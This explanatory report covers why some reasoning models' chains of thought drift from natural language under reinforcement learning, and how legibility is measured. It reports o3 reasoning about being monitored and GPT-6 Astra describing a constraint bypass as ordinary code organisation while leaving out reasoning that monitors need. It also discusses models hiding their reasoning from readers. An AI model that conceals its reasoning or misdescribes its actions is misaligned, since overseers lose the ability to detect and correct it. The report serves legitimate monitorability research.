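# Why some reasoning models drift from natural language under reinforcement learning and others stay readable

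## How reasoning models are trained and what drift looks like

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called the *chain of thought*, before it answers. Developers teach models to produce useful chains of thought mainly through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The reward usually doesn't depend on how the working is worded. In some training runs the wording stays close to that of a person thinking aloud, while in others it moves away from ordinary human language, which researchers call *language drift*. Safety researchers care about the difference because they read chains of thought for signs of cheating or deception.

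Two short samples give an idea of the range. The Chinese company DeepSeek printed a solution by an intermediate version of its model R1 in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Near the start, the model wrote, "Hmm, okay, let me break this down." An intermediate version of OpenAI's o3, working on a task whose instructions ruled out code, wrote, "using code to compute is parted of conversation—they may monitor". Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published that sample in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). DeepSeek had filtered its solutions for readability, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya chose their sample to illustrate reasoning about oversight, so neither is random.

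From public descriptions, the two models seem to be trained in similar ways. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek gives the same account of R1. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, commenting under 1a3orn's forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026), argues that OpenAI's chains of thought, at their strangest, are stranger than any other lab's, and that strangeness seems unrelated to capability across labs. Schoen replies in the same thread that outsiders don't know what the other labs did to their models' reasoning text. Much of the disagreement is about stages of training that companies rarely describe.

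### The stages of training

DeepSeek has described R1's training in enough detail to follow stage by stage. The first stage is *pretraining*, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This produces the *base model*. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, including a lot of math and code. The base model may be one cause of drift, because reinforcement learning can only start from what the network already tends to write. DeepSeek suggests in the Nature supplement that training on two languages might explain why an early version of R1 mixed languages.

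The next stage is the *cold start*, which uses *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), or training the model to reproduce given texts. Here the texts are examples of worked reasoning. To produce thousands of them, DeepSeek sampled solutions from an experimental model, R1-Zero, and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the output again. To remove mixed languages, DeepSeek instructed the rewriting model to translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

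Readability can therefore also come from supervised examples. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 uses "I" more often, and DeepSeek attributes R1's vivid style mainly to the company's own engineering. The "Hmm, okay" in the sample above may come as much from the people who prepared the examples as from reinforcement learning.

The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For R1, the verifiable problems included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. A program compares a mathematical answer with the reference answer, or runs submitted code against tests. *F-GRPO* (2026) says that a correct response usually earns 1 and an incorrect one 0 or −1, based only on whether the final answer is correct. R1-Zero also earned reward for putting its reasoning between the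 required markers, but this did not restrict the wording.

The three remaining candidate causes arise at this stage. The first is the choice of *task*, particularly whether the base model could already solve such problems some of the time. The second is the *amount and settings* of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates, each on 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Over that run, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The third is *reward design*. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek added a *language-consistency reward*, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language.

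*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning, without the cold-start examples or language-consistency reward used for R1. Its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The comparison with R1 is informative, but it doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the reward, because DeepSeek changed both together.

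*Later fine-tuning* gives the developer another chance to shape the text. DeepSeek sampled solutions from the partly trained R1 and discarded wrong ones. It also removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, because the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". It kept about 600,000 reasoning examples, added some 200,000 examples of other tasks, and ran supervised fine-tuning again. A second round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

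Those last rewards are a different kind, used in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that RLHF takes its score from a second model that has learned human preferences, while RLVR takes it from a check against ground truth. This matters for drift because a preference model's score can depend on style. DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, but scored harmlessness on the reasoning as well. Supervised data and reward design therefore enter training twice, and a finished model's chain of thought may reflect training that came after RLVR.

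### How one update works

The algorithm behind R1, and behind many open experiments on drift, is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). For each question the current model writes a group of G answers, each with its own chain of thought. The program gives answer i a reward r_i. GRPO then compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

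A_i is the *advantage*. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is about +3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards do not differ, so the model learns nothing from the group.

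Training then raises the probability of answers with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, but caps how much a single update can gain from the change. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so an odd word in a correct solution is reinforced along with the step that solved the problem. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional model to predict the eventual reward from a partial answer. DeepSeek found this hard for long chains of thought, because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote first.

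Many runs also include a brake, the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the model for moving away from a reference model. DeepSeek's version subtracts this from the training objective:

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1\right)$$

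Here π_ref(o_i | q) is the probability the reference model assigns to answer o_i for question q, and π_θ(o_i | q) is the probability under the model in training. The expression is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart in either direction. The coefficient β sets how heavily this penalty counts in training.

The effect of the KL penalty depends on the reference model. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over R1-Zero's run. After the first replacement, the penalty applied to divergence from a recent copy of the model and no longer directly limited distance from the base model. DeepSeek describes this choice in the supplement as a balance between stable training and room to explore over thousands of steps. A run with a fixed reference would be constrained differently, even if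 both reports listed "a KL penalty" among their settings.

### Kinds of drift

"Strange reasoning text" covers several phenomena. *Language mixing* is switching between human languages within one chain of thought. In 1a3orn's samples from DeepSeek V3.2, a successor to R1's base model, the Chinese 至少 ("at least") appears in otherwise English reasoning and makes sense in context. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in the system card of OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for the earlier GPT-5. The foreign words often fitted the surrounding English, though they were more common where the reasoning was stuck in a loop.

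Mixing languages may not always count as drift. Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that bilingual people switch languages too. A model can also abandon the intended language altogether, though the resulting text may still be perfectly readable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a project on reasoning in Greek, cites earlier evidence that GRPO-style training shifts reasoning back towards a model's dominant language.

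*Clipped shorthand* drops words that a careful writer would keep. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, includes a fragment of planning about code in its 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, "that may be costly; but ok", which a programmer could have typed. 1a3orn found that V3.2's sentences lose verbs and spaces as a single chain of thought gets longer. Because this change happens within one answer, it does not by itself show that training changed the model's style. Showing that would require samples from several points in the same training run.

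In *semantic drift*, a model keeps using ordinary words but their meanings change. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had samples from o3 in which "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more frequent as reinforcement learning went on, and referred more often to something outside the scenario that might be observing or grading the model. Finding these shifts took extensive manual review because each word looks harmless on its own.

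Sullivan and Koller give a much milder example from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In one question, a groomer charges $100, less a 30% discount. After RLVR, the model mistakenly writes that "the total cost of the dog is $100" but still reaches the correct answer of $70. A copy of the base model trained on human-written solutions just calculates the discount and the cost. Readers of the RLVR version have to work out that "the dog" means the grooming.

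*Repeated filler words* are recognisable words that recur without an apparent function in the sentence. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". *Gibberish* consists of unrelated tokens that a reader can't make sense of. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning from a METR evaluation in which stray quotation marks surround the words "Ear illusions." The boundary between these two categories is blurry, and "illusions" appears in both examples. These examples don't establish how common such passages are or which reports of them are accurate.

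There is some reason to think the kinds of drift have different causes. Schoen says o3's semantic drift arose during the reinforcement learning that built its capabilities, but attributes most of the extreme repetition to later safety training, which applied supervised fine-tuning directly to the chain of thought. nostalgebraist accepts that reinforcement learning probably didn't produce the repetition, but still finds the earlier o3 text much less legible than other models' reasoning. If Schoen's timing is right, a single readability score for the finished o3 would combine the effects of two training stages. The cause of the repetition may not explain "watchers", and a stray Chinese word may be unrelated to both.

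### Readable, faithful and monitorable text

*Legibility* is how well a human or another model can follow the chain of thought. *Faithfulness* is whether the text reflects the process that produced the answer, and *monitorability* is whether an observer can use the text to detect something about the model's behaviour. A chain of thought can have one of these properties without the others. o3's "they may monitor" is in a broken sentence but still reveals that the model was considering surveillance, while fluent prose can omit the consideration that decided the answer. When Sullivan and Koller gave their RLVR-trained Llama models a chain of thought from a different question, the probability of the original answer fell by roughly 0.6 on average, so the answer still depended on the less legible text. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether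 the reasoning affects the answer and whether it is explicit enough to lead an outside reader to the same one. During RLVR, both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Monitoring can still succeed where a task forces the model to reason in text. In METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use.

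## Measuring readability and checking which reported cases hold up

Evidence of drift comes from judge models that score chains of thought, counts of odd words or foreign characters, and tests of whether another model can use the reasoning. These measures can give different results for the same model because they detect different kinds of drift. The results of one widely discussed comparison also depended on which company was running the models.

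### Four ways to measure readability

The most direct method is to have another language model, called a *judge model*, score the chain of thought for legibility. Arun Jose did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), where a higher score means less legible text. A judge model can score thousands of chains of thought and detect gibberish without a list of words to look for. But it can also mark down text that is merely difficult. nostalgebraist's *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), which repeats part of Jose's experiment, includes GPT-4o's explanations for some of its scores. One explanation was that the notation "may confuse readers unfamiliar with SMILES" (a way of writing molecules as strings of characters). That criticism is as much about chemistry as about the writing. A judge model could also miss a word like o3's "watchers",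 which is ordinary English with a changed meaning.

Researchers can avoid using a judge by dividing a word's frequency in the chain of thought by its frequency in ordinary web text. This ratio is good at finding odd vocabulary, but its size is easy to misread because rare words can reach much higher ratios than common ones. A word that appears once in ten million words of web text and six times per thousand words of reasoning has a ratio of 60,000. A common word like "but" could never get near that, however much a model overused it. Some difference from web text is also normal, since people working through problems write "wait" and "check" more often than web pages do. And word counts can't show whether a word has kept its meaning.

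The simplest measure of language mixing is the share of tokens in a non-Latin script, such as Chinese or Cyrillic. It is objective and easy to compute, but it misses foreign words written in the Latin alphabet, such as "PHÂN" and "runzálló" in Jose's worst samples from R1. It also counts a Chinese word that fits the sentence the same way as a random character.

The remaining approach is to test whether another model can use the reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, call this *transfer utility*. They show a weaker model the beginning of a chain of thought, let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens, and check its answer. They repeat this with longer and longer beginnings until the weaker model has the whole text. The main score is an average over all those lengths:

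$$\text{FOTU}(T) = \frac{1}{|X_T|} \sum_{x \in X_T} \mu_T(x)$$

FOTU stands for first-order transfer utility. T is the model that wrote the reasoning, μ_T(x) is the weaker models' average accuracy after reading the first x% of it, and X_T is the set of percentages tested, in steps of 2. If accuracy climbs steadily from 20% to 100% as the weaker models read more, the score is about 60%. If accuracy stays at 20% until the last tenth of the text and then jumps to 100%, the score is only 28%, even though the final accuracy is the same.

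Roytburg and colleagues applied this to 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The readers were two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked first on transfer utility and DeepSeek-R1 ranked third. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, at 81%, but ranked eleventh. Across all models, accuracy had a weak negative correlation with transfer utility (−0.39).

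A model can rank low without using strange language. GPT-OSS-120B writes concisely and repeats itself little, so its readers may fail because it skips steps they need. Longer chains of thought also tend to score higher, although adjusting for length leaves the ranking broadly similar. Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had solved, which is a more serious limit for studying drift. A model that writes clearly on these problems but unreadably on harder ones would still score well.

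Some evidence suggests that the score matters for oversight. Roytburg and colleagues inserted errors into mathematical reasoning and asked Phi-3-Mini to judge which solutions were wrong. The *precision* of its judgments (the share of flagged solutions that were wrong) correlated at 0.90 with the writers' transfer utility. On graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared after a correction for length. Small models may not know enough science to check the facts, however clear the reasoning is.

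Results depend heavily on how much of the text the reader model gets. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports that models given another model's complete chain of thought were nearly as accurate as the model that wrote it. The average gap was 0.17 points on AIME competition problems, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. But a complete chain of thought often states the answer, and a reader that finds it can ignore the rest. Giving the reader only part of the text is a harder test, and Sullivan and Koller also use a version of it. Models can still cope with unfamiliar styles on this test. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), the very small Qwen3-0.6B benefited from partial reasoning by GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different family that writes quite differently. Success on such a test shows that the text contains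 usable information, but not that a person could follow it.

### Jose's comparison of 14 models

Jose tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and removed the answer choices to make the questions harder. The ten reasoning models were DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3-235B, and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. Jose compared them with four models classed as non-reasoning: DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, and two smaller models trained on R1's output through supervised fine-tuning.

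Every reasoning model Jose tested except Claude sometimes wrote illegible chains of thought before returning to legible text for its answer. The mean illegibility score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1 and 3.78 for QwQ. The worst passages were gibberish, such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", which R1 wrote in the middle of a chemistry problem. Chains of thought usually started out clear and became less legible. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause. Model size seemed to have little effect on legibility.

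To test whether QwQ was using the illegible text, Jose then split each chain of thought into chunks, cut it off where the judge's score first reached 6, and made QwQ answer immediately from what was left. Incorrect answers rose by 36%, and Jose concluded that the illegible portions were useful to the model.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because cutting the text at the first illegible chunk also removes everything after it, including any clear reasoning. Suppose a model adds up four numbers, writes some nonsense halfway through, and then finishes the sum. Stopping it at the nonsense would hurt its accuracy even if the nonsense contributed nothing. Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters instead of 5,000 and got similar results. Smaller chunks make the cut more precise, but the later reasoning is still lost. An unusual, abrupt ending might also disrupt the model's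 answer. A better test would delete only the nonsense, though it can be hard to tell which words are nonsense. Jose asked a Claude model to explain one garbled passage that contained the right answer, and the model couldn't make sense of it.

Jose also took 100 samples per question from QwQ and checked whether the more legible attempts were correct more often. They were on some questions but were correct less often on others, and the average correlation was close to zero (0.061). This is decent evidence against the idea that QwQ had found a private notation that works better than English, because then the illegible attempts should have been correct more often. It doesn't show that the illegible text was useless, since it might have helped QwQ as much as legible text would.

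Jose also found more illegible reasoning on harder questions. Harder questions lead to longer chains of thought, which have more room to deteriorate, so Jose divided the illegibility scores by length. This helps, but it may not fully remove the effect of length, because illegibility isn't proportional to length if text stays clear for several thousand words and then breaks down.

### The re-run of R1 with another host

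DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, the numbers that define the network, so any company with the right hardware can run the model. Jose used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to such companies. These companies may store the weights at lower precision to save money, or configure the software incorrectly. Either can damage the model's text without producing an error message.

nostalgebraist had used R1 a lot and normally found its reasoning fluent, even on long, hard problems. Jose's samples looked more like what R1 produces on a badly configured server, which nostalgebraist calls "token soup". This kind of gibberish can turn up in final answers as well as in reasoning.

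To check, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the first 100 GPQA-Diamond questions, with three samples per question and GPT-4o as the judge. Jose's requests had gone to Targon, which no longer offered R1 through OpenRouter, so nostalgebraist used Novita instead. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts used the same 8-bit format for the weights. A trial also included Microsoft's Azure, but Azure often returned empty answers, so the final comparison uses only Novita.

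| R1 on GPQA-Diamond | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.305 | 2.280 |
| Standard deviation | 2.135 | 0.755 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the Novita responses scored above 5, and only three scored 5, including the one with the SMILES notation. About a fifth of the Targon responses scored 7 or more. Jose's paper gives an even higher figure, which nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce from the published files, but the gap between the hosts is large with either figure.

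DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there was no official version to compare against. The accuracy figures still help show which host was at fault, because it would be odd for a faulty setup to make R1 both clearer and more accurate. The difference in accuracy was largest where Targon's text was worst. On questions where Targon's text averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. This comparison probably overstates Novita's advantage slightly, because it selects questions on which Targon happened to do badly. The figures for the full set of questions don't have that problem.

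### What remains of Jose's findings

In a reply to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose was convinced by the argument that the results were "contaminated by bad inference setups" and agreed that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose had chosen hosts by OpenRouter's labels, and said that testing the model's capability on each host would have been better. Jose also mentioned feedback that the judge had inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, though this seemed a smaller problem.

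Jose still defends the QwQ tests as evidence that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. Jose also thinks the Qwen results depend less on the host, but isn't confident about that. Jose adds that illegible reasoning could help a model even if legible reasoning would have helped it more, and this would still be a problem for anyone monitoring the model. nostalgebraist accepts the distinction and says the re-run was only meant to show that the gibberish was no better than legible text. nostalgebraist suspects that Targon's gibberish didn't help R1 at all, but hasn't tested this.

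The claim that R1 often reasons illegibly therefore doesn't hold up. If R1 is legible when it runs properly, comparing it with DeepSeek-V3 no longer shows that reinforcement learning made it illegible. The comparison with Claude is also weaker evidence than it seemed. Anyone can host R1 or QwQ, but only Anthropic and its cloud partners can run Claude, so poor hosting could explain why R1 and QwQ appeared less legible than Claude.

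The re-run didn't include R1-Zero, and Jose's score for it may have the same problem as the score for R1. But DeepSeek reported poor readability and mixed languages in R1-Zero from its own experiments, which didn't depend on OpenRouter. The near-zero correlation for QwQ is still useful, though nobody has checked the host. The link with harder questions is less certain, because a server fault that builds up over a long text would also affect answers to hard questions more.

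Readers who find Jose's paper through a citation may not learn about the re-run. Roytburg and colleagues, for instance, cite it for scoring legibility with a judge but don't mention the correction. Their own results don't rely on Jose's. They rank R1 third and QwQ fourth of 12 for transfer utility, which fits better with legible reasoning than with garbled text, at least on the easier problems they used.

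### Better-attested cases

The strongest evidence of drift concerns o3. OpenAI ran the model, so errors by an outside host can't explain the strange words. In an earlier joint study of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unintended goals, Apollo Research and OpenAI compared o3's vocabulary with web text from around 2017. The word "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in o3's reasoning. The ratio is so high partly because the word is rare elsewhere, but the study also found that unusual terms became more common during general capability training. These terms were more frequent on GPQA science questions than in the scheming tests, so they weren't just a response to deception scenarios.

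Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI tracked how o3's word meanings changed during a single reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. This is better evidence of drift than comparing finished models. They also found that the model used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research group, more often than "OpenAI", and applied it loosely to things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. Even in the environment where the word was most common, it appeared only about once per 3,000 tokens, so a reader could go through a lot of o3's reasoning without noticing the pattern. Outsiders can't repeat the count because OpenAI keeps the raw text private.

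GPT-5 seems to have some of the same habits. METR noticed that it also used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. The excerpts METR published contain "overshadow" and "illusions", which o3 also uses, and isolated lines such as "Now sedation." These samples are real, but METR selected them and described such text as occasional, so they don't give a rate. They do show the limits of script counts, because GPT-5 looks almost perfectly clean by Apollo's script count of 0.016%, or about 1 token in 6,000.

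Apollo's figure for GPT-5.3-Codex was 0.55%, or about 1 token in 180. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also gives 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2, so the increase was recent, not steady from GPT-5 onwards. Apollo tested a near-final version of the model on tasks about deception and sabotage, and the rate in everyday coding could differ. Because foreign words are more common in repetitive loops, a few very long loops could account for much of the figure.

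The published evidence for late 2026 is more about missing text than strange text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure this, OpenAI gave an automated monitor only the task and the chain of thought and asked it about the model's behaviour. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and Astra more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When the chains of thought were longer, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in one on destructive actions and one on health questions.

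Some of Astra's wording was also less clear. When the only way to complete a coding task was to break a constraint, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more likely to say it was bypassing the constraint. A search for odd words or foreign characters would not flag Astra's descriptions.

OpenAI also prints reasoning from three models on one physics problem, which came with an instruction to alternate capital and small letters. GPT-5.5 writes in clipped notes, such as "Need follow weird instruction". Sol soon switches to bare calculation, possibly to get around the instruction, and Astra follows it, so the samples from Sol and Astra are weak evidence of how those models normally write. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning text from Astra, Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 and finds that Astra's is the shortest, the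 least repetitive and the hardest for weaker models to use.

There is less evidence that some models stay readable than that o3 drifts, because fewer people publish statistics about text that looks normal. The evidence for R1 is the re-run, and the evidence for Claude is Jose's scores, which cover only models from 2025 and earlier. For other open-weight models, the evidence is mostly the experience of people who read a lot of their output. 1a3orn looked at hundreds of chains of thought from several of these models and found what looked like hurried human notes, with nothing like o3's vocabulary.

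| Model | Kind of drift | Main evidence | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Semantic drift; repeated filler words | Word frequencies against web text; changes in meaning during training | Strong that drift occurred, but outsiders can't check the raw text |
| GPT-5 | Some gibberish and filler words; very little language mixing | METR's excerpts; Apollo's script count | Real examples, but selected, with no overall rate for gibberish |
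| GPT-5.3-Codex | Language mixing | 0.55% of reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | Good for mixing on Apollo's tests; everyday use unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Very short or empty reasoning; some vague wording | Monitoring tests by OpenAI | Good for monitorability; little on vocabulary |
| R1-Zero | Language mixing; poor readability | DeepSeek's own report; Jose's judge scores | DeepSeek's account is first-hand; Jose's score may reflect hosting |
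| R1 | Little or none when hosted well | Re-run by nostalgebraist | Good, though from one host and 100 questions |
| QwQ | Some gibberish reported | Jose's scores; fourth of 12 in the ranking by Roytburg and colleagues | Unsettled until someone repeats the test with a checked host |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Clipped shorthand; occasional Chinese | 1a3orn's samples | Clear examples, but no overall rate |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Concise text that small models struggle to continue | Eleventh of 12 in the ranking by Roytburg and colleagues | Good for transfer utility; weak for strangeness |
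| Claude (six versions) | None found | Jose's judge scores | Moderate; older models and a single judge |

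## Why rewarding only correct answers allows drift but does not force it

When a program checks only the final answer, a clear solution and a strange one earn the same reward if both are correct. Odd wording can therefore spread, but it has no general advantage. Whether a particular word spreads depends on which answers it appears in, and partly on luck.

### How a useless word can spread

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question and three are correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Suppose also that the word "lantern" appears in two of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones, without affecting whether any of them is correct. Each word gets the advantage of its answer, so the total for "lantern" is 2 × 1.29 − 0.77, or about +1.8, and the update makes the word more likely.

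Working out which parts of an answer earned the reward is the *credit assignment* problem, and GRPO barely addresses it. If a word appears in three of eight answers, and three of the eight are correct, there are 56 ways to place the word. In 16 of them, it lands in at least two correct answers and gets a push of +1.8 or more. In 30, it lands in one correct answer and gets a push of about −0.26, and in the other 10 it lands in none and gets −2.3. The average over all 56 is zero, so training doesn't consistently make a word more or less likely if the word has no connection to accuracy. Each update also covers many questions (32 for R1-Zero), so much of the random variation cancels out.

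Training can make a useless word more common if the word tends to appear near something useful. Suppose the model often writes "lantern" just after checking its arithmetic. Checking makes a correct answer more likely, so training raises the probability of "lantern" on average for as long as the two occur together.

Once a useless word appears in every answer, rewarding correct answers won't remove it. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so if all eight answers contain "lantern", the advantages applied to that word also add up to zero. A harmful word appears more often in wrong answers, so training makes it less likely. Rewarding correct answers therefore discourages only changes to the text that make the model worse at the task.

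Text that stays in the chain of thought but does nothing is sometimes called *vestigial reasoning*, by analogy with organs that an animal has inherited but no longer uses. Strictly, the term applies only to text that was once useful. For example, a model might need to write out every step of a multiplication early in training, later learn to multiply without the steps, and keep writing them because the reward doesn't penalize them. "Lantern" never helped, but in a finished model it would be hard to distinguish from text that once did.

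### Six possible causes

1a3orn has proposed six explanations for strange chains of thought, one of which is that useless text spreads alongside good reasoning. 1a3orn calls such text a *spandrel*, biologists' term for a by-product of evolution, and compares it to the red socks an athlete wears to every big game after winning some in them. The table lists all six explanations and what each predicts would happen if a researcher deleted the strange text, or rewrote it in plain English, and let the model continue.

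| Explanation | How the strange text arises | Effect of deleting it | Effect of rewriting it in plain English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better language | The new wording works better for the task than English does | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls, or the text gets longer |
| Spandrels | Useless text appears alongside good reasoning | Little or none | Little or none |
| Context refresh | Filler helps the model leave a line of thought that isn't working | Accuracy falls | Accuracy may fall if the rewrite restores the old line of thought |
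| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its reasoning from readers | Accuracy falls if the hidden reasoning matters | Same accuracy, but easier to monitor |
| Natural drift | Wording changes at random, without getting better or worse | Accuracy falls | Little or none |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned procedures interfere with each other | None, or accuracy improves | None, or accuracy improves |

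These explanations can overlap. For example, a word might spread by accident and later turn out to be useful. The table also assumes that the edit itself doesn't confuse the model. Such confusion was one of the problems with Jose's truncation test on QwQ.

1a3orn proposes context refresh with a specific kind of transcript in mind. In one, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and then returns coherently to the question. If such repetition sometimes helps a model abandon a failing line of reasoning, training will reinforce it. But the transcript would look the same if o3 had recovered despite the repetition, so it can't show whether the repetition helped.

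1a3orn finds deliberate obfuscation the least believable explanation, at least where developers don't train on the content of the chain of thought. Credit assignment supports this view, because a model graded only on its answer gets no more reward for hiding a thought than for stating it plainly. Concealment would have to spread by chance or alongside something that helps the model answer correctly.

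A better language or a useful interruption would earn more reward by leading to more correct answers, while natural drift needs no such advantage. One way to narrow the list of explanations is therefore to measure whether a kind of wording spreads because of its connection with reward or by chance.

### Separating selection from chance

Researchers have recently begun to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for describing these pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition. They hope measurements will give researchers a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

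Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study traits that the reward doesn't target but that spread or disappear during training anyway. They show that these changes follow the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. For a trait that depends only on the text, the equation is

$$\Delta T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

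T_t is the average level of the trait at step t, and ΔT_t is its change over one update. The score s measures how much of the trait an answer has. For example, s could be 1 if the answer contains "lantern" and 0 if it doesn't. The weight ω_t is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose 20% of answers contain "lantern" and an update makes those answers 10% more likely. The covariance is 0.02, so the word's share rises from 20% to 22%.

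Soubki and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with 512 questions, each with 16 possible answers. Every answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Some answers also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. It could not appear if no answer had it at the start. The simulation confirms that a trait with no effect on reward can spread through correlation alone. But because the researchers built in the correlation, the simulation doesn't show how often odd words are correlated with good reasoning in a real model.

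They also trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They tracked 15 patterns of activity inside the network: five with a strong positive correlation with reward at the start, five with a strong negative one, and five with almost none. The correlated patterns generally moved in the expected direction and levelled off after three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. The uncorrelated ones sometimes moved for a while but stayed near their starting levels overall. This is some evidence that traits don't drift very far by chance, though the run had only 20 updates and tracked internal activity rather than words.

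In another of their experiments, an even smaller model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with an answer suggested by "another person". The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When only 10% or 25% were right, which is no better than guessing among four options, it learned to ignore them. Rewarding correctness clearly produced an unwanted habit here, but following the suggestions did help the model during training, so the habit is more like a shortcut than a useless word.

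The Price equation doesn't by itself separate selection from luck. The weight ω_t reflects the update that happened, including any accidents of sampling. In the example with eight answers, the covariance would be positive even though "lantern" had no real connection with accuracy. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them.

Repeating the run with different random seeds would help distinguish selection from luck, because only selection should push a word in the same direction each time. Sullivan and Koller trained several copies of each model, and where RLVR made the text less legible, the copies also had more trouble following one another's text. The copies may have drifted in different directions, but less legible text would be harder for any reader to follow.

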